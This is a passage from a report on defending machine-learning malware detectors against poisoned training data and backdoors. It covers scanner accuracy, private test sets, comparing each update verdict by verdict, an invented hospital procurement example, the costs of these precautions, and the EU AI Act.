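If both scanners have to agree, about two-thirds of the alarms are right, but the scanners miss one more backdoor. The last row is probably closer to reality, because an accidental weakness in a clean model can easily fool two scanners that both look for triggers. Comparing the suspect model's weights with a trusted original would be a more independent check. Reese and colleagues note that detection becomes much easier when the investigator has the public model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from.

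The same calculation applies when a company scans a single model before buying it. If the chance of a backdoor was 1 in 1,000 before the scan, an alarm raises it to about 4%, which is enough to justify an investigation but not an accusation. A clean result lowers it to about 1 in 9,800. Both figures hold only for backdoors like those used to test the scanner.

### Trials on private data and monitoring after updates

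A trial on the organisation's own data can expose damage that a supplier's published scores conceal, provided the supplier has not seen the test.

The best evidence for this kind of check comes from Shapira and colleagues, whose family-by-family test caught nearly all attempts to hide a whole malware family. Like other trials, it would miss a backdoor whose trigger was not in the test files.

After each update, a security team can run the old and new versions on the same files and examine every changed verdict. This is more informative than comparing overall accuracy, because gains on some files can hide losses on others. Comparing verdicts can't reveal poison that both versions have learned.

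Defenders have also tried checking each input as it reaches the model. One TrojAI team trained a program to reject suspicious images of street signs and achieved a fidelity of 0.79. But when Xin and colleagues tried this kind of check on detectors that read raw program files, it stopped none of the triggered malware, so success with images is poor evidence that a defence will work on malware.

### Buying a malware detector

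An invented purchase shows how these measures fit together. A hospital group wants a malware detector for its 8,000 computers, and the vendor will send a new model every month. The hospital can't inspect the training data and has no reference collection of backdoored detectors, so it begins with questions that the vendor should be able to answer:

- Where do the harmless training files come from, and how much can any one source contribute?
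- How long does the vendor wait before it accepts a label, and does it check the label against more than other products' verdicts?
- Which outside models and datasets does the product use, and in which exact versions?
- Where does the vendor keep its signing key, and who can use it?
- Will the vendor tell customers if it finds poisoned data, and can they go back to an earlier model?

A vendor may have good commercial reasons for not naming its data sources, but it should be able to describe its controls. If it has never rejected a suspicious batch of files, it may not have received any, or it may not be checking for them.

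The hospital then builds a private test set of 2,000 malicious files from its past incidents and 20,000 harmless ones, including the unusual medical software its staff use. It runs the trial on a machine with no outside connection, because many security products upload unfamiliar files to the vendor, and the test set would then no longer be private.

The current model catches 1,900 of the malicious files and next month's catches 1,905, so the update looks like a small improvement. The file-by-file comparison tells a different story:

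1,900 + 25 newly caught − 20 newly missed = 1,905.

Of the 20 files that the new model misses, 17 contain the same odd string from an installer. The vendor may have dropped a rule that caused false alarms, or harmless files with that string may have entered the training data. The hospital holds back the update and asks the vendor about the cause. The vendor can then search its recent training files for the string and retrain without the files that contain it.

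The hospital also runs a second detector on its most important servers. If the second detector catches 90% of the files that a backdoor lets past the first, an attacker using that backdoor has a 10% chance of getting through instead of 100%. This works only if the second vendor trained on different data, because products that learn from the same threat feed may learn the same trigger, and products that license the same engine are effectively the same detector.

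The hospital also keeps signed copies of earlier models and practises switching back to them. A rollback helps if the poisoned data arrived with the latest update. If the data entered the training set eight months ago, last month's model was trained on it too, so the hospital also keeps a year-old copy. That copy would be a poor defence against current malware but is useful for comparison.

### What the precautions cost

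The biggest drawback is delay. If about 560,000 new malware samples appear each day, a hospital that holds an update for three days goes without whatever the vendor has learned from some 1.7 million of them. For most organisations, ordinary new malware is a more certain danger than a poisoned update, so a long hold could easily do more harm than good. The hospital can reduce the lost protection by accepting urgent lists of known malicious files at once and delaying only new models. It can also install each new model on 400 computers first and on the rest a few days later.

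These measures also take staff time and raise more false alarms. Reviewing the 45 changed verdicts at 20 minutes each takes 15 hours a month. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, and the servers receive 5,000 new harmless files a week, adding a second detector raises weekly false alarms from 50 to about 100. A small company could hardly afford this, but several hospitals could share a test team, provided they kept the test files away from their suppliers.

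### The duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resistant to attack. Article 15 names data poisoning and the manipulation of pretrained components among the threats that providers must address where appropriate. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

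Most defensive AI tools will probably fall outside this duty even then. The Act's list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. This suggests that a malware detector at a power company would not be covered on that ground. A tool could still be high-risk for another reason. For instance, one that monitors employees' behaviour to find insider threats might come under the Act's rules on AI in the workplace. The hospital's malware detector almost certainly would not, so any promise about filtering, disclosure or rollback would have to come from its contract with the vendor.
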